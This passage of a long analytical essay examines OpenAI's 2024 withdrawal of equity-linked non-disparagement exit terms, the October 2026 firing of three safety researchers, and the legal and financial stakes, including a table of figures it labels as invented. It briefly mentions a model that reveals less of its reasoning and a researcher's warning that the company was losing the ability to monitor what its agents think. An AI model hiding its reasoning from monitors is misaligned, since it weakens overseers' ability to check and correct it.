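The letters from Congress seem to have led OpenAI to restate its earlier concessions more firmly but not to offer new terms, partly because it had already given up the terms that were hardest to defend. It could still have released people from mutual clauses, or guaranteed that it would never exclude a critic from a tender offer. The senators asked for something very close to that guarantee and didn't get it. Although their letter was much more formal than anything a former employee could send, it achieved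 less than the pressure from staff and reporters in May and June.

### Whether OpenAI was already fixing the problem

Kwon and Altman gave the press a smaller role in the correction. Kwon told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and Altman said the team had been fixing the paperwork since then. If they were right, OpenAI had already found the fault and had started fixing it when Vox reported on it.

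The account could be true. A month before the apology was mid-April, and Kokotajlo refused to sign in April and told OpenAI that he thought its policy was unethical. That objection, from a researcher willing to give up most of his family's wealth, might have led a manager to read the paperwork properly. This is a guess, because neither executive said the team found the problem this way. If it is right, a departing employee started the correction from inside before any journalist was involved.

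The company's behaviour that spring is the main reason for doubt. Its representatives were telling people that they had seven days to sign and that refusing could affect their equity. Kokotajlo later wrote that the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI both made clear that he would lose his vested units. We don't have exact dates for these messages, so some or all of them may have come before the team noticed anything. If any came after, OpenAI was still using terms it knew to be wrong. It could reasonably have needed a month to rewrite the contract, but only an afternoon to tell the people who sent out the forms to stop mentioning equity.

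OpenAI's first answer to Vox also doesn't fit well with the account that a repair had been under way for a month. The natural reply to Piper's question would have been that the company had found the problem and was changing the documents. Instead, the spokesperson said that the statement reflected reality. This is only weak evidence, since press officers often don't know what the lawyers are working on.

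In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, added a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the company's practices, Fortune (2025) reported. If Markov is right, the terms did not surprise Altman in May 2024, and his account of the repair also deserves less trust. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and was giving his view of what Altman knew. Even if Altman wasn't telling the truth, Kwon may have been truthful about when the repair began.

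Even if Altman and Kwon were entirely accurate, their account could explain at most why OpenAI improved the paperwork for people who had yet to resign. Altman said the team was fixing the standard exit paperwork, which future leavers would sign. His offer to fix old agreements "too" sounds like an addition. Neither executive said that OpenAI had been planning, before 17 May, to release the hundreds of people who had already signed.

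### What else was happening that week

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike had just resigned when Piper's report appeared. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever left with a friendly message. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then said on the morning of the report that safety had taken second place to products. Their departures helped make the exit terms news, because people were already wondering why former staff said so little and found an answer in the report. The same story might have drawn much less attention a year earlier.

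OpenAI was also in a dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson, who said it had imitated her voice for ChatGPT after she declined to provide it. The company announced on 20 May that it would withdraw the voice, two days before it promised to release former staff. Perhaps it was trying to end as many public arguments as it could that week, and would have held out longer over the exit terms in a quieter month. But it didn't reverse its recent decision to disband the Superalignment team, despite Leike's criticism.

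Anger among current staff seems more important than either of these. Sources told Vox that its first report had caused a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns. Larry Albukerk, who helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, told CNBC that treating former employees as opponents sends a message to current ones. OpenAI told its current staff about the release on 22 May, a day before it wrote to the former employees it was releasing.

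The release didn't satisfy everyone. An employee who resigned in early June wrote in a company-wide channel that the leadership's responses had left his trust in them "completely broken". He asked how anyone could trust Altman to develop powerful AI responsibly when Altman had failed at the much simpler task of not threatening departing employees. Two weeks later OpenAI changed the rules on share sales.

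Most of the staff seem to have learned about the terms from Vox, so the publicity helped cause their anger. The secrecy clause had kept their former colleagues from telling them. After the report, the whole workforce knew about a problem that each departing employee had faced alone, and the workforce was probably the group OpenAI could least risk upsetting.

### How much the timing proves

OpenAI had tied equity to its exit papers since 2019. It kept the condition for more than 200 weeks and dropped it in the week after Vox's report, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the report had no influence on the decision. The timing is much weaker evidence against Kwon's account that a repair began in mid-April. If that repair was equally likely to finish in any of the next 13 weeks, it had about an 8 percent chance of finishing in that week. It is also quite possible that a repair was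 under way and the report made OpenAI finish it early.

The way the concessions grew is better evidence, and it suggests that OpenAI was working out under pressure how much it had to give up. It first protected people who had refused to sign, then offered help to signers who asked for it, then wrote to former staff without being asked, and a month later changed the rules on selling. Most of these steps came just after someone had pointed out what the previous offer lacked. If OpenAI had been carrying out a plan from April, it would more likely have announced all of it on 17 May, when it most needed something to announce.

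Publicity very probably made the correction happen sooner, and probably made it much broader than it would otherwise have been. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have corrected anything without publicity. It might well have issued new paperwork for future leavers that summer anyway, but I would want to see a dated draft of that paperwork, or an instruction from April to stop sending the old letter, before giving OpenAI much credit for it.

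Neither executive described any earlier plan for the people who had already signed, and OpenAI had left their agreements in place for up to five years.

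## What former employees reported after the release

OpenAI promised in May 2024 to contact its former employees and release them, but few of them said publicly that it had. On 30 May, a week after the notices went out, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out who was still under the old agreement. The post listed former staff, partly from data supplied by AI Watch, a site that tracks people working on AI safety, and asked anyone free of the agreement to say so in a comment or by email. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed; five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them.

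### Whether the release reached everyone

The figure of 500 is probably too high, because it counts former OpenAI employees rather than confirmed signatures. Four of the people the post first singled out for their senior safety or policy jobs later gave their own accounts. Three had never signed, and OpenAI had recently released the fourth, Beth Barnes of METR. People who never signed could safely say so, so we can't conclude that three quarters of the whole list had never signed, but being on the list was clearly weak evidence of having signed.

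Five is certainly too low a count of the people OpenAI had released, because the promise of secrecy made silence very hard to interpret. The post's remedy was based on the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret order to hand over customer data. If such an order arrives, the company deletes the statement, and readers can infer why. In the version for OpenAI, people who were free to speak would say so, and the more of them who did, the more readers could infer from the silence of the others.

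Nora's silence was almost no evidence that she was still bound when only five colleagues had announced their release. Suppose that 25 of 500 signers were still bound and Nora had said nothing. Before anyone spoke up, the chance that she was one of the 25 was 5 percent. After five released colleagues spoke up, it was still about 5 percent. If 400 had done so, it would have been 25 percent, and people might reasonably have started asking her about it.

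Even people who had received a notice could feel unable to mention it. The former employee from 2017 wrote under the post that OpenAI had released him from the promise not to criticise it, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he thought he could not say that he "used to be bound". He stayed quiet until he had asked the company's personnel department for permission and received it. He admitted that he might have been unusually cautious. Jacob Hilton, who had also received a notice, suggested more ordinary reasons for staying quiet: people worried about the remaining legal ambiguity, wanted time to think, disliked controversy, or had no wish to disparage a former employer.

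Kelsey Piper replied under the post that she was "quite confident" the release had been wide. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release emails went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had since confirmed it. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual clauses. People who had left before 2019 did not reliably receive it, but they could reliably get released by writing to the company and asking. She had also published a number where anyone still bound could reach her privately, and nobody had contacted her that way.

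Piper's first six sources are good evidence that the release was not a sham, but much weaker evidence that nobody was left out. If OpenAI had released only half of the signers, there would be less than a 2 percent chance that six picked at random had all been released. If it had quietly left out five awkward people among 500, that chance would be about 94 percent. The post raised this second possibility because it seemed strange that so few people in government and safety testing had spoken up. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released them too, if they had ever signed. She pointed out that leaving people out after promising to release them would be unpopular, hard to hide and not very useful to a company already under heavy criticism.

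Piper's account is more convincing because she had talked to the people concerned, while the post relied mostly on an absence of evidence. Bloomberg's more cautious phrase, "a majority of past employees", is compatible with her account. But people who left before 2019 had to ask to be released, which was a defect because anyone who didn't know that asking would work had little reason to ask. The exception for mutual non-disparagement terms also covered some of the best-informed critics OpenAI could have had. Piper said it included Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, and Hilton guessed it covered them and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

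### Different notices for different people

Former employees who compared their emails found that OpenAI had not sent everyone the same thing.

| Recipient | What OpenAI offered | The promise to keep the agreement secret |
|---|---|---|
| Some people who left after 2019 | It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | Apparently covered, as part of the whole agreement |
| Beth Barnes | Release from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms of the general release, and no intention to enforce similar terms elsewhere | Not covered |
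| The former employee from 2017 | Release from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" | Not covered until he asked |

The notice with the widest scope covered every clause but did not release people from any of them. The notice to the 2017 employee used the language of an actual release but left the secrecy promise in force. A former employee would have wanted a notice that formally released them from every clause.

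Barnes doubted whether an email could release her from the agreement she had signed, which could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. OpenAI had notified her, as she put it, "informally". She wasn't especially worried, because lawyers had told her that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable, and she thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be completely against OpenAI's interests. She is probably right, since an arbitrator would be unsympathetic to a company that pursued someone after telling them in writing that they were free. Still, a former employee would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the release was valid, and a short document signed by both sides would have removed the doubt.

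### Who spoke afterwards

The first collective statement, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came in early June 2024, less than two weeks after the notices. Eleven of its signatories were from OpenAI, but some of them had no exit agreement to be released from. They either still worked there or, like Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had refused to sign. The release mattered most clearly for Hilton, who had been under the agreement until shortly before and still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

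The signatories gave few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The newsletter was sympathetic but found the letter thin, and it reported the signatories' explanation that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. That explanation is convenient and an outsider can't check it, but it is also what one would expect if OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism and kept the ban on disclosing private information.

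Kokotajlo kept criticising OpenAI. In August he told Fortune (2024) that people inside the company who were trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, faced a "chilling effect". He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Because Kokotajlo had never signed the non-disparagement terms, his interviews can't show what the release did for people who had.

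The interventions of 2025 are better evidence because more people took part and because they addressed OpenAI's plan to restructure in a way that would have ended its non-profit parent's control. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, including Hilton, who had been bound by the non-disparagement terms, and Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger, who had not. Former staff also joined an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the plan. Fortune reported that the signatories argued that removing non-profit control would threaten OpenAI's charitable purpose and take away the two officials' power to protect the public.

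The argument against OpenAI's restructuring needs very little secret information, because anyone could read the company's founding documents and public plans. A non-disparagement clause might therefore have kept former employees from making it, though a confidentiality clause would not have. If the release made a difference anywhere, it should be in campaigns like these, where a former employee's name adds weight to an argument that outsiders could also make. But the campaigns had leaders who had never been bound, so they might well have happened anyway with fewer names attached. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing how often people who had signed the terms criticised OpenAI before and after May 2024, and doing the same for people who never signed. Even then, the restructuring would complicate the comparison because it gave everybody something new to object to.

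### Restraints that the release left in place

Barnes thought that other pressures did more than non-disparagement clauses to keep people quiet. She wrote that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies outside a small circle of people they trusted. They had confidentiality duties, and the companies also had informal power over them. A company could become less willing to collaborate on research, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic, fire the critic's colleagues, or spread false accounts of the critic's conduct. Many researchers also restrained themselves because they wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

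She favoured clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when that means revealing confidential information. She also liked a proposal for companies to mark certain public commitments as "underlined statements", to which employees could anonymously attach public corrections. For example, if a company underlined a promise to pause development at some level of capability, an employee who knew that nobody was preparing to keep it could say so without giving their name or an interview.

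Barnes's organisation, METR, depends on AI companies for access to their models, so she had more reason than most former employees to notice informal power and to value a reputation for discretion. Someone who had left the industry to write a book might have ranked the restraints differently. METR's later behaviour largely fit her account. According to KJZZ, it declined to comment when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, including OpenAI's technical contact for METR. METR may not have known enough to comment, but it also had a continuing relationship with OpenAI to protect.

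### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had criticised OpenAI openly while they worked there. The blogger thezvi collected some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 percent. Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say it.

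A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the news site's source, and according to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, who had been helping METR examine the hack of Hugging Face. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

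OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers it fired had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

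Each of the three reported being given a different, more specific reason. Korbak wrote that the company told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR had been his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email, using access she had once needed for recruiting and had asked the company to remove. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

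All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed OpenAI's secrets from the proposal before sending it to him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI's research leaders rejected that in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

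OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. A model's internal design is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Even Anthropic, which gave METR's staff unusually broad access that same month, withheld its model designs from them because the designs might leak. Most companies would have fired someone who passed such designs to an outsider. Self-deleting messages also leave neither side with a record, although Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

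Still, OpenAI could have privately told each of them in writing what they had mishandled. This would have been easy if the evidence was solid. The three say they never received such an explanation, and Balesni publicly invited the company to send one. That counts somewhat against OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether the official reason was a pretext.

The three's later actions are more informative about the 2024 reversal. On 8 October, about a week after losing their jobs, they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, and each posted a personal account. OpenAI replied the next day, defending the firings but saying it agreed with the letter's recommendations. In November they criticised the company again, over its terms for outside safety assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Balesni's account of watching auditors, in his last week,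 negotiate for small improvements in their access when Altman had already publicly promised them nearly the same access as an employee.

Whatever exit papers OpenAI offered them, the three had parted from the company on very bad terms and could still attack it by name, repeatedly, two and a half years after the reversal. This is the best sign that the change lasted, although three people willing to fight in public are not a random sample of those who left.

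### Whether the dismissals bear out Barnes's view

Both accounts of the dismissals fit what Barnes had written in 2024, and neither involves non-disparagement terms. OpenAI either dismissed the three researchers under its confidentiality rules, as it says, or used its power as an employer against people who had become inconvenient, as the researchers say.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Former employees commented freely, including Girish Sastry, who accused OpenAI of a habit of "vague explanations", and Pamela Mishkin, who warned that the firings would discourage dissent. By thezvi's account, current employees did not comment. In the spring of 2024, people lost their freedom to criticise OpenAI when they left, but by October 2026 former employees could speak fairly easily and those who wanted to stay had the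 most to fear.

The same letter contains evidence of a better period before the firings. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as saying that until then they had been able to disagree openly, which was "part of what made OpenAI special". They had no obvious reason to flatter the company. Kokotajlo had described a less open place in August 2024, but he was talking about publishing research and had left that April. OpenAI may therefore have become more tolerant of critics after the reversal, then less tolerant again when the disagreement was about its most valuable secrets.

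Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and why it was a firing offence, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Abolishing a non-disparagement clause for leavers would not have changed the fact that these two employees raised the problem internally and the public learned of it only after the damage.

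The case offers Barnes only limited support, though. OpenAI had given up its non-disparagement terms in 2024, so any restraint that operated in 2026 had to be something else. Evidence that the remaining restraints are strong doesn't show that the non-disparagement terms were weak. A fair test would need a company that still uses such clauses, and departing employees who have something critical to say publicly.

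### What the release could not restore

Former employees' silence probably mattered most in November 2023, when the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he returned five days later. Most of the old board then left, including, according to Fortune, three members who had focused on AGI safety.

The November 2023 dispute was about whether Altman could be trusted, and former employees were obvious witnesses. Most of those who had left since 2019 had probably signed the exit agreement, and almost nobody outside the company knew about it. A journalist or an investor who heard few complaints from them that week could easily have counted this in Altman's favour. Even speaking privately to a director carried some risk, because the agreement barred disparaging statements to "any third party" and did not make clear whether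 that included board members. A former employee would have had five days to get legal advice on the question.

Releasing former staff from their non-disparagement terms earlier would quite possibly have changed nothing. Current employees had signed no exit agreement, and they overwhelmingly backed Altman, though many also had equity whose value depended on the company surviving. Former employees would still have been bound by their confidentiality promises, and they would have had only five days to organise. But the people deciding could at least have learned something from who stayed silent. The release came six months later, after the decision had been made.

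The damage is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not say. In the discussion under the *Canaries* post, one commenter proposed a test for whether the agreement had compromised someone in a position of public trust. It required that the person had made a judgement about OpenAI and said something bland, and that evidence later emerged that they had known of something bad and kept quiet because of the non-disparagement clause, not ordinary confidentiality. The test is a fair standard to meet before accusing an individual, but it is nearly useless for measuring the total harm, because usually only the person's own confession could show why they kept quiet. Another participant had already asked how anyone could get such evidence.

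If 500 people signed and only one in fifty would otherwise have given a warning worth hearing, the public missed ten warnings over about five years. The true number could be close to zero if most signers felt as Barnes did, or it could be several times higher.

A person released in 2024 could still describe what they had seen in 2021, and a historian or a court might find it very useful. Todor Markov's 2025 declaration about what Altman had known of the exit terms was testimony of this kind, whether or not Markov had been bound. Warnings lose their value much faster than testimony. The complaint about Bing reached the public more than a year after the model did, too late to delay the launch for testing.

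## What the reversal cost OpenAI in law and money

OpenAI said it had never cancelled a vested unit. If so, it had no equity to give back in May 2024. Had it cancelled 300 units from each of twenty people like Nora, it would have had to restore equity worth $30 million at $5,000 a unit, or $60 million if the price had doubled. It might also have owed something to anyone who had missed a share sale in the meantime. Instead, it gave up the threat of cancelling equity and perhaps several hundred non-disparagement promises. These were worth much less to OpenAI if no court or arbitrator would have enforced them, so the argument that the correction succeeded because OpenAI gave up little depends partly on the law.

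### Whether Nora's own equity could pay for her silence

Soon after Vox's first report, a lawyer argued online that the promise of silence was "completely unenforceable", but cautioned that they were not licensed in California or Delaware and had not seen the contracts. The post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, relies on general principles of contract law.

The argument starts from the same principle as the EEOC's guidance, that a company cannot obtain a binding promise from someone by offering her only what she already owns. While Nora worked at OpenAI, the company could impose new terms on her in return for keeping her job, because it could dismiss her at any time. After she resigned, it could offer her only the 300 units she already owned.

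OpenAI's best reply is that the units were conditional on a release from the start, so signing one would complete an existing bargain and OpenAI would not have to give anything new in return. This argument is fairly strong for the waiver of legal claims, which the holding-company agreement described, but much weaker for the non-disparagement promise, which the agreement did not mention.

The lawyer's first caveat was that the original contract might define "general release" in an unusual way, and the law presumes that people have read what they sign. OpenAI's contract did not define the term unusually, but it let the company decide what form of release was acceptable. Courts in California and Delaware generally expect a party with that kind of discretion to use it in good faith. An arbitrator could well have found that discretion over the form of the release did not allow OpenAI to add a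 lifelong ban on criticism.

The second caveat was that OpenAI might have offered something extra, however small, since the law doesn't require the two sides to exchange equal value. The lawyer suggested a mutual non-disparagement clause as "the trick I would use to make it enforceable". That may be another reason why OpenAI left mutual clauses out of the release. Perhaps it gave up only the promises it couldn't enforce, in which case it conceded very little.

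### California and Delaware

OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where a law known as the Silenced No More Act has since 2022 barred separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment. The law also gives departing workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day limit normally included five business days, but only four in a week with a public holiday. The law would not have protected Nora's opinion that a set of safety tests looked rushed, because the tests were legal.

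California also forbids employers from demanding a release in exchange for wages already due. This helps Nora only if her units were wages and she had earned them. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let an employer keep the restricted stock of a man who had resigned before it vested, because he had not met the condition for earning it. Nora's claim is stronger because she had worked past every vesting date for her 300 units. OpenAI could answer that signing the release was another condition for earning the units, or that a capped claim on future profits is an investment, not a wage.

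The strongest authority on OpenAI's side comes from Delaware, whose law usually governs the internal agreements of companies formed there. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (January 2024), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against six former partners of a financial firm. Their partnership agreement spread certain payments over the years after a partner left and let the firm withhold those payments if the partner competed with it. A lower court had found these terms unreasonable and refused to enforce them. The Supreme Court reversed because the agreement did not forbid partners to compete and only let the firm stop paying those who did. It gave great weight to the freedom of experienced parties to make their own bargains. In December 2024, the same court extended the rule beyond partnerships in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, a dispute over a corporation's stock units.

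The reasoning in *Cantor* seems to fit Nora's case if we replace "compete" with "criticise", because she was free to speak but could not keep her equity if she did. The ruling was only four months old when Vox published its story, so OpenAI's lawyers had a recent precedent to cite.

It would have helped them only in part. The agreement that Cantor's partners joined stated the rule on competition, whereas Nora's agreement said nothing about criticism. A California court might also have declined to apply Delaware law to someone who lived and worked in California. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), California's Supreme Court refused to let a company end a retired employee's pension for joining a competitor, nearly the opposite of *Cantor*. The Delaware cases therefore support cancelling units when someone refuses to sign a plain waiver, but give much less support to taking $1.5 million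 from someone for publishing an article.

### The labour board

Such clauses had become riskier in 2023, when the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), the ruling covers non-supervisory employees, and the underlying right to discuss pay and working conditions also applies in workplaces without a union. If Nora was not a manager, she had a good argument that OpenAI could not stop her telling former colleagues what its exit papers demanded. Her post about rushed tests probably fell outside the rule, since it concerned risks to the public and not her working conditions. OpenAI could also have pointed to its agreement's exception for collective action.

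The Board applied *McLaren Macomb* again on 7 April 2026, in a case about the phone retailer Prime Communications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026) describes a non-disparagement clause that the retailer meant to be "as broad as possible" and a ban on discussing the agreement, much like the secrecy promise in OpenAI's agreements. According to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*, the Board declined to reconsider *McLaren* because it lacked the three votes it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent. In May an NLRB judge relied on *McLaren* against another employer, Detrex, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026).

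The ruling may not last much longer. A third Republican joined the Board in August 2026. That month its general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren* among the precedents she wants to overturn, and she has asked the Board to do so in a pending case, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. The ruling remained binding on 19 November, but Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) notes that no court can review Carey's decision not to prosecute a charge. She could therefore drop a worker's charge even if the law supports it. National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Explicitly Sidesteps the NLRB’s McLaren Macomb Decision* reports that the federal appeals court that reviewed *McLaren* had avoided the question of severance agreements.

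In May 2024, the NLRB's guidance was for regional offices to apply *McLaren* even to agreements that people had already signed. The acting general counsel withdrew that guidance in February 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). But the Board cannot fine employers. It could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw the clauses and tell its staff, which OpenAI did anyway.

### The complaint to the SEC

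The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, can fine those who break its Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements with its clients. An $18 million penalty would have been about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation.

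OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that summer and wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter represented "one or more" anonymous people and that Senator Grassley's office supplied a copy. Warren and Trahan's August letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024), quotes its four main allegations:

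- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even though the agreements broke securities law.
- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowing.

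The last allegation closely resembles the Monolith case. The first two don't fit the 2024 release that Vox published, which let Nora go to government agencies. But the whistleblowers were complaining about employment agreements as well as exit papers, and OpenAI had used more than one version, so the letter and the published release could both be accurate.

The whistleblowers complained more than a month after the reversal, so their complaint can't have caused it. But the rule was already in force, and OpenAI's lawyers may have worried about it in May. Dropping the terms avoided only the additional risk of continuing to use them, because the SEC could still penalise the company for having used them. The whistleblowers asked for this in their letter, arguing that enforcement was critical "even if OpenAI is making reforms".

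Grassley (2024) asked Altman to provide the revised agreements by 15 August. By the same date, he wanted to know how many employees since 2023 had asked OpenAI for permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. His third question was how many SEC investigations the company had faced and how each had ended. The question about permission was shrewd, but the answer could have been hard to interpret, because a total of zero might mean either that employees knew they didn't need permission or that nobody had dared to ask.

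Meanwhile, OpenAI had changed more of its paperwork than the May notices promised. According to Senator Warren's office, OpenAI told five senators in a letter from Kwon on 31 July that it had followed up with staff that month and updated the relevant documents, and that its employee handbook now allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. The question was sensible because a company can usually rewrite a handbook on its own, while an agreement binds the person who signed it.

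No public reply to Grassley or public outcome of the SEC complaint is known, so the direct legal cost of the old terms is uncertain. The precedents suggest that OpenAI could easily have paid it.

### Keeping the threat or dropping it

The figures below are invented and cover one year at a company like OpenAI. "Value of silence" is what the company would gain if every former employee withheld all criticism that confidentiality duties don't already prevent. The expected benefit of keeping the threat is that value multiplied by the chance that the threat holds.

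| Invented figures, in $ million | While the terms are secret | After they become public |
|---|---|---|
| Value of silence | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the threat holds | 60% | 20% |
| Expected benefit of keeping the threat | 60 | 20 |
| Expected legal cost | 1 | 5 |
| Cost in hiring and retention | 2 | 50 |
| Cost to reputation | 5 | 25 |
| **Net result of keeping the threat** | **+52** | **−60** |
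| **Net result of dropping it** | **−7** | **−7** |

Publicity makes the threat less likely to hold because former employees can now compare notes, find lawyers and count on public sympathy. The $50 million for hiring and retention is the cost of replacing ten senior people who leave or turn down a job, at $5 million each. Dropping the threat costs $1 million for lawyers and notices and $6 million in severance pay, which the company needs because it can no longer use people's own equity to get them to waive legal claims. If 200 people leave in a year, it might have to offer each of them $30,000 to sign a waiver that used to cost it nothing.

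With these numbers, the company should keep the threat while it is secret and drop it once it is public. By dropping it after it becomes public, the company gives up silence worth an expected $20 million and pays $7 million, a total of about 0.03 percent of $86 billion. If it had dropped the threat while it was still secret, it would have given up $60 million of expected silence and paid the same $7 million. Publicity is therefore part of the reason the concession was fairly cheap, so the low-cost and visibility explanations partly overlap.

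Keeping the threat is worse than dropping it even if some of the assumptions change. If the expected legal cost after publicity were zero, keeping it would still lose $55 million. If nobody quit or turned down a job, it would lose $10 million, still slightly worse than dropping it. The law matters more through its effect on the chance that the threat holds. But a confident legal opinion that kept that chance at 60 percent would not be enough on its own, because the company would need about 73 percent to break even.

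The value of silence matters most and is the hardest figure to estimate. If it were above $365 million, the company should keep the threat even after publicity. That is less than half of one percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation, and one credible warning during a funding round might do that much damage. An executive who feared such a warning could have regarded the reversal as expensive.

Later events suggest, though not conclusively, that silence was worth less than that. Former employees criticised OpenAI repeatedly after the release, and investors still valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, according to the National Law Review. We can't know what the valuation would have been without the criticism. Some of the people OpenAI released also opposed its restructuring, which was worth far more than $365 million to the company, but the campaign against it might well have gone ahead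 without them.

Nobody has published a calculation like this from inside OpenAI, and the company may never have made one. It may have acted because staff were furious or because Altman was embarrassed, as he said he was. The example shows only that a purely self-interested company could reasonably have made the same choice.

### What OpenAI kept

The estimate is low largely because OpenAI gave up so little of its control over what former staff can disclose. After the reversal it still had:

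- confidentiality duties covering its models, research and plans;
- mutual non-disparagement clauses with a few former employees;
- waivers of legal claims from people who had signed, at least where the notice released them only from other clauses;
- control over when share sales take place, and priority for current staff in them.

The confidentiality duties are by far the most valuable of these. Suppose Nora knows that OpenAI planned thirty days of safety tests for a model and allowed four. After the release, she can write that the published tests look rushed, but a reader can dismiss that as a former employee's opinion. She still cannot reveal the two numbers that would make the reader believe her. Beth Barnes had ranked confidentiality above non-disparagement as a restraint for much the same reason.

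The reversal is therefore a weak test of what OpenAI would do if a correction were expensive. OpenAI gave up a restriction that few people would defend and that it might not have been able to enforce, while keeping the one that protected its most valuable information.

### Whether the terms could return

OpenAI's May 2024 promise covered "Vested Units", which it no longer grants. When it restructured in October 2025, employees and former employees received about 26 percent of the new company, according to National Law Review. OpenAI now grants restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver ordinary shares once certain conditions are met. These grants come with new contracts, and the 2024 promise does not obviously limit what OpenAI can put in them.

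Ordinary shares are harder to take back once an employee has received them. But private companies often deliver the shares only after a sale or a stock-market listing, even if the employee has worked the required years. If OpenAI's units work this way, someone who left before then would again have earned equity that the company still held. *LKQ v. Rutledge* concerned restricted stock units, so changing the type of equity wouldn't take OpenAI outside the Delaware rule either.

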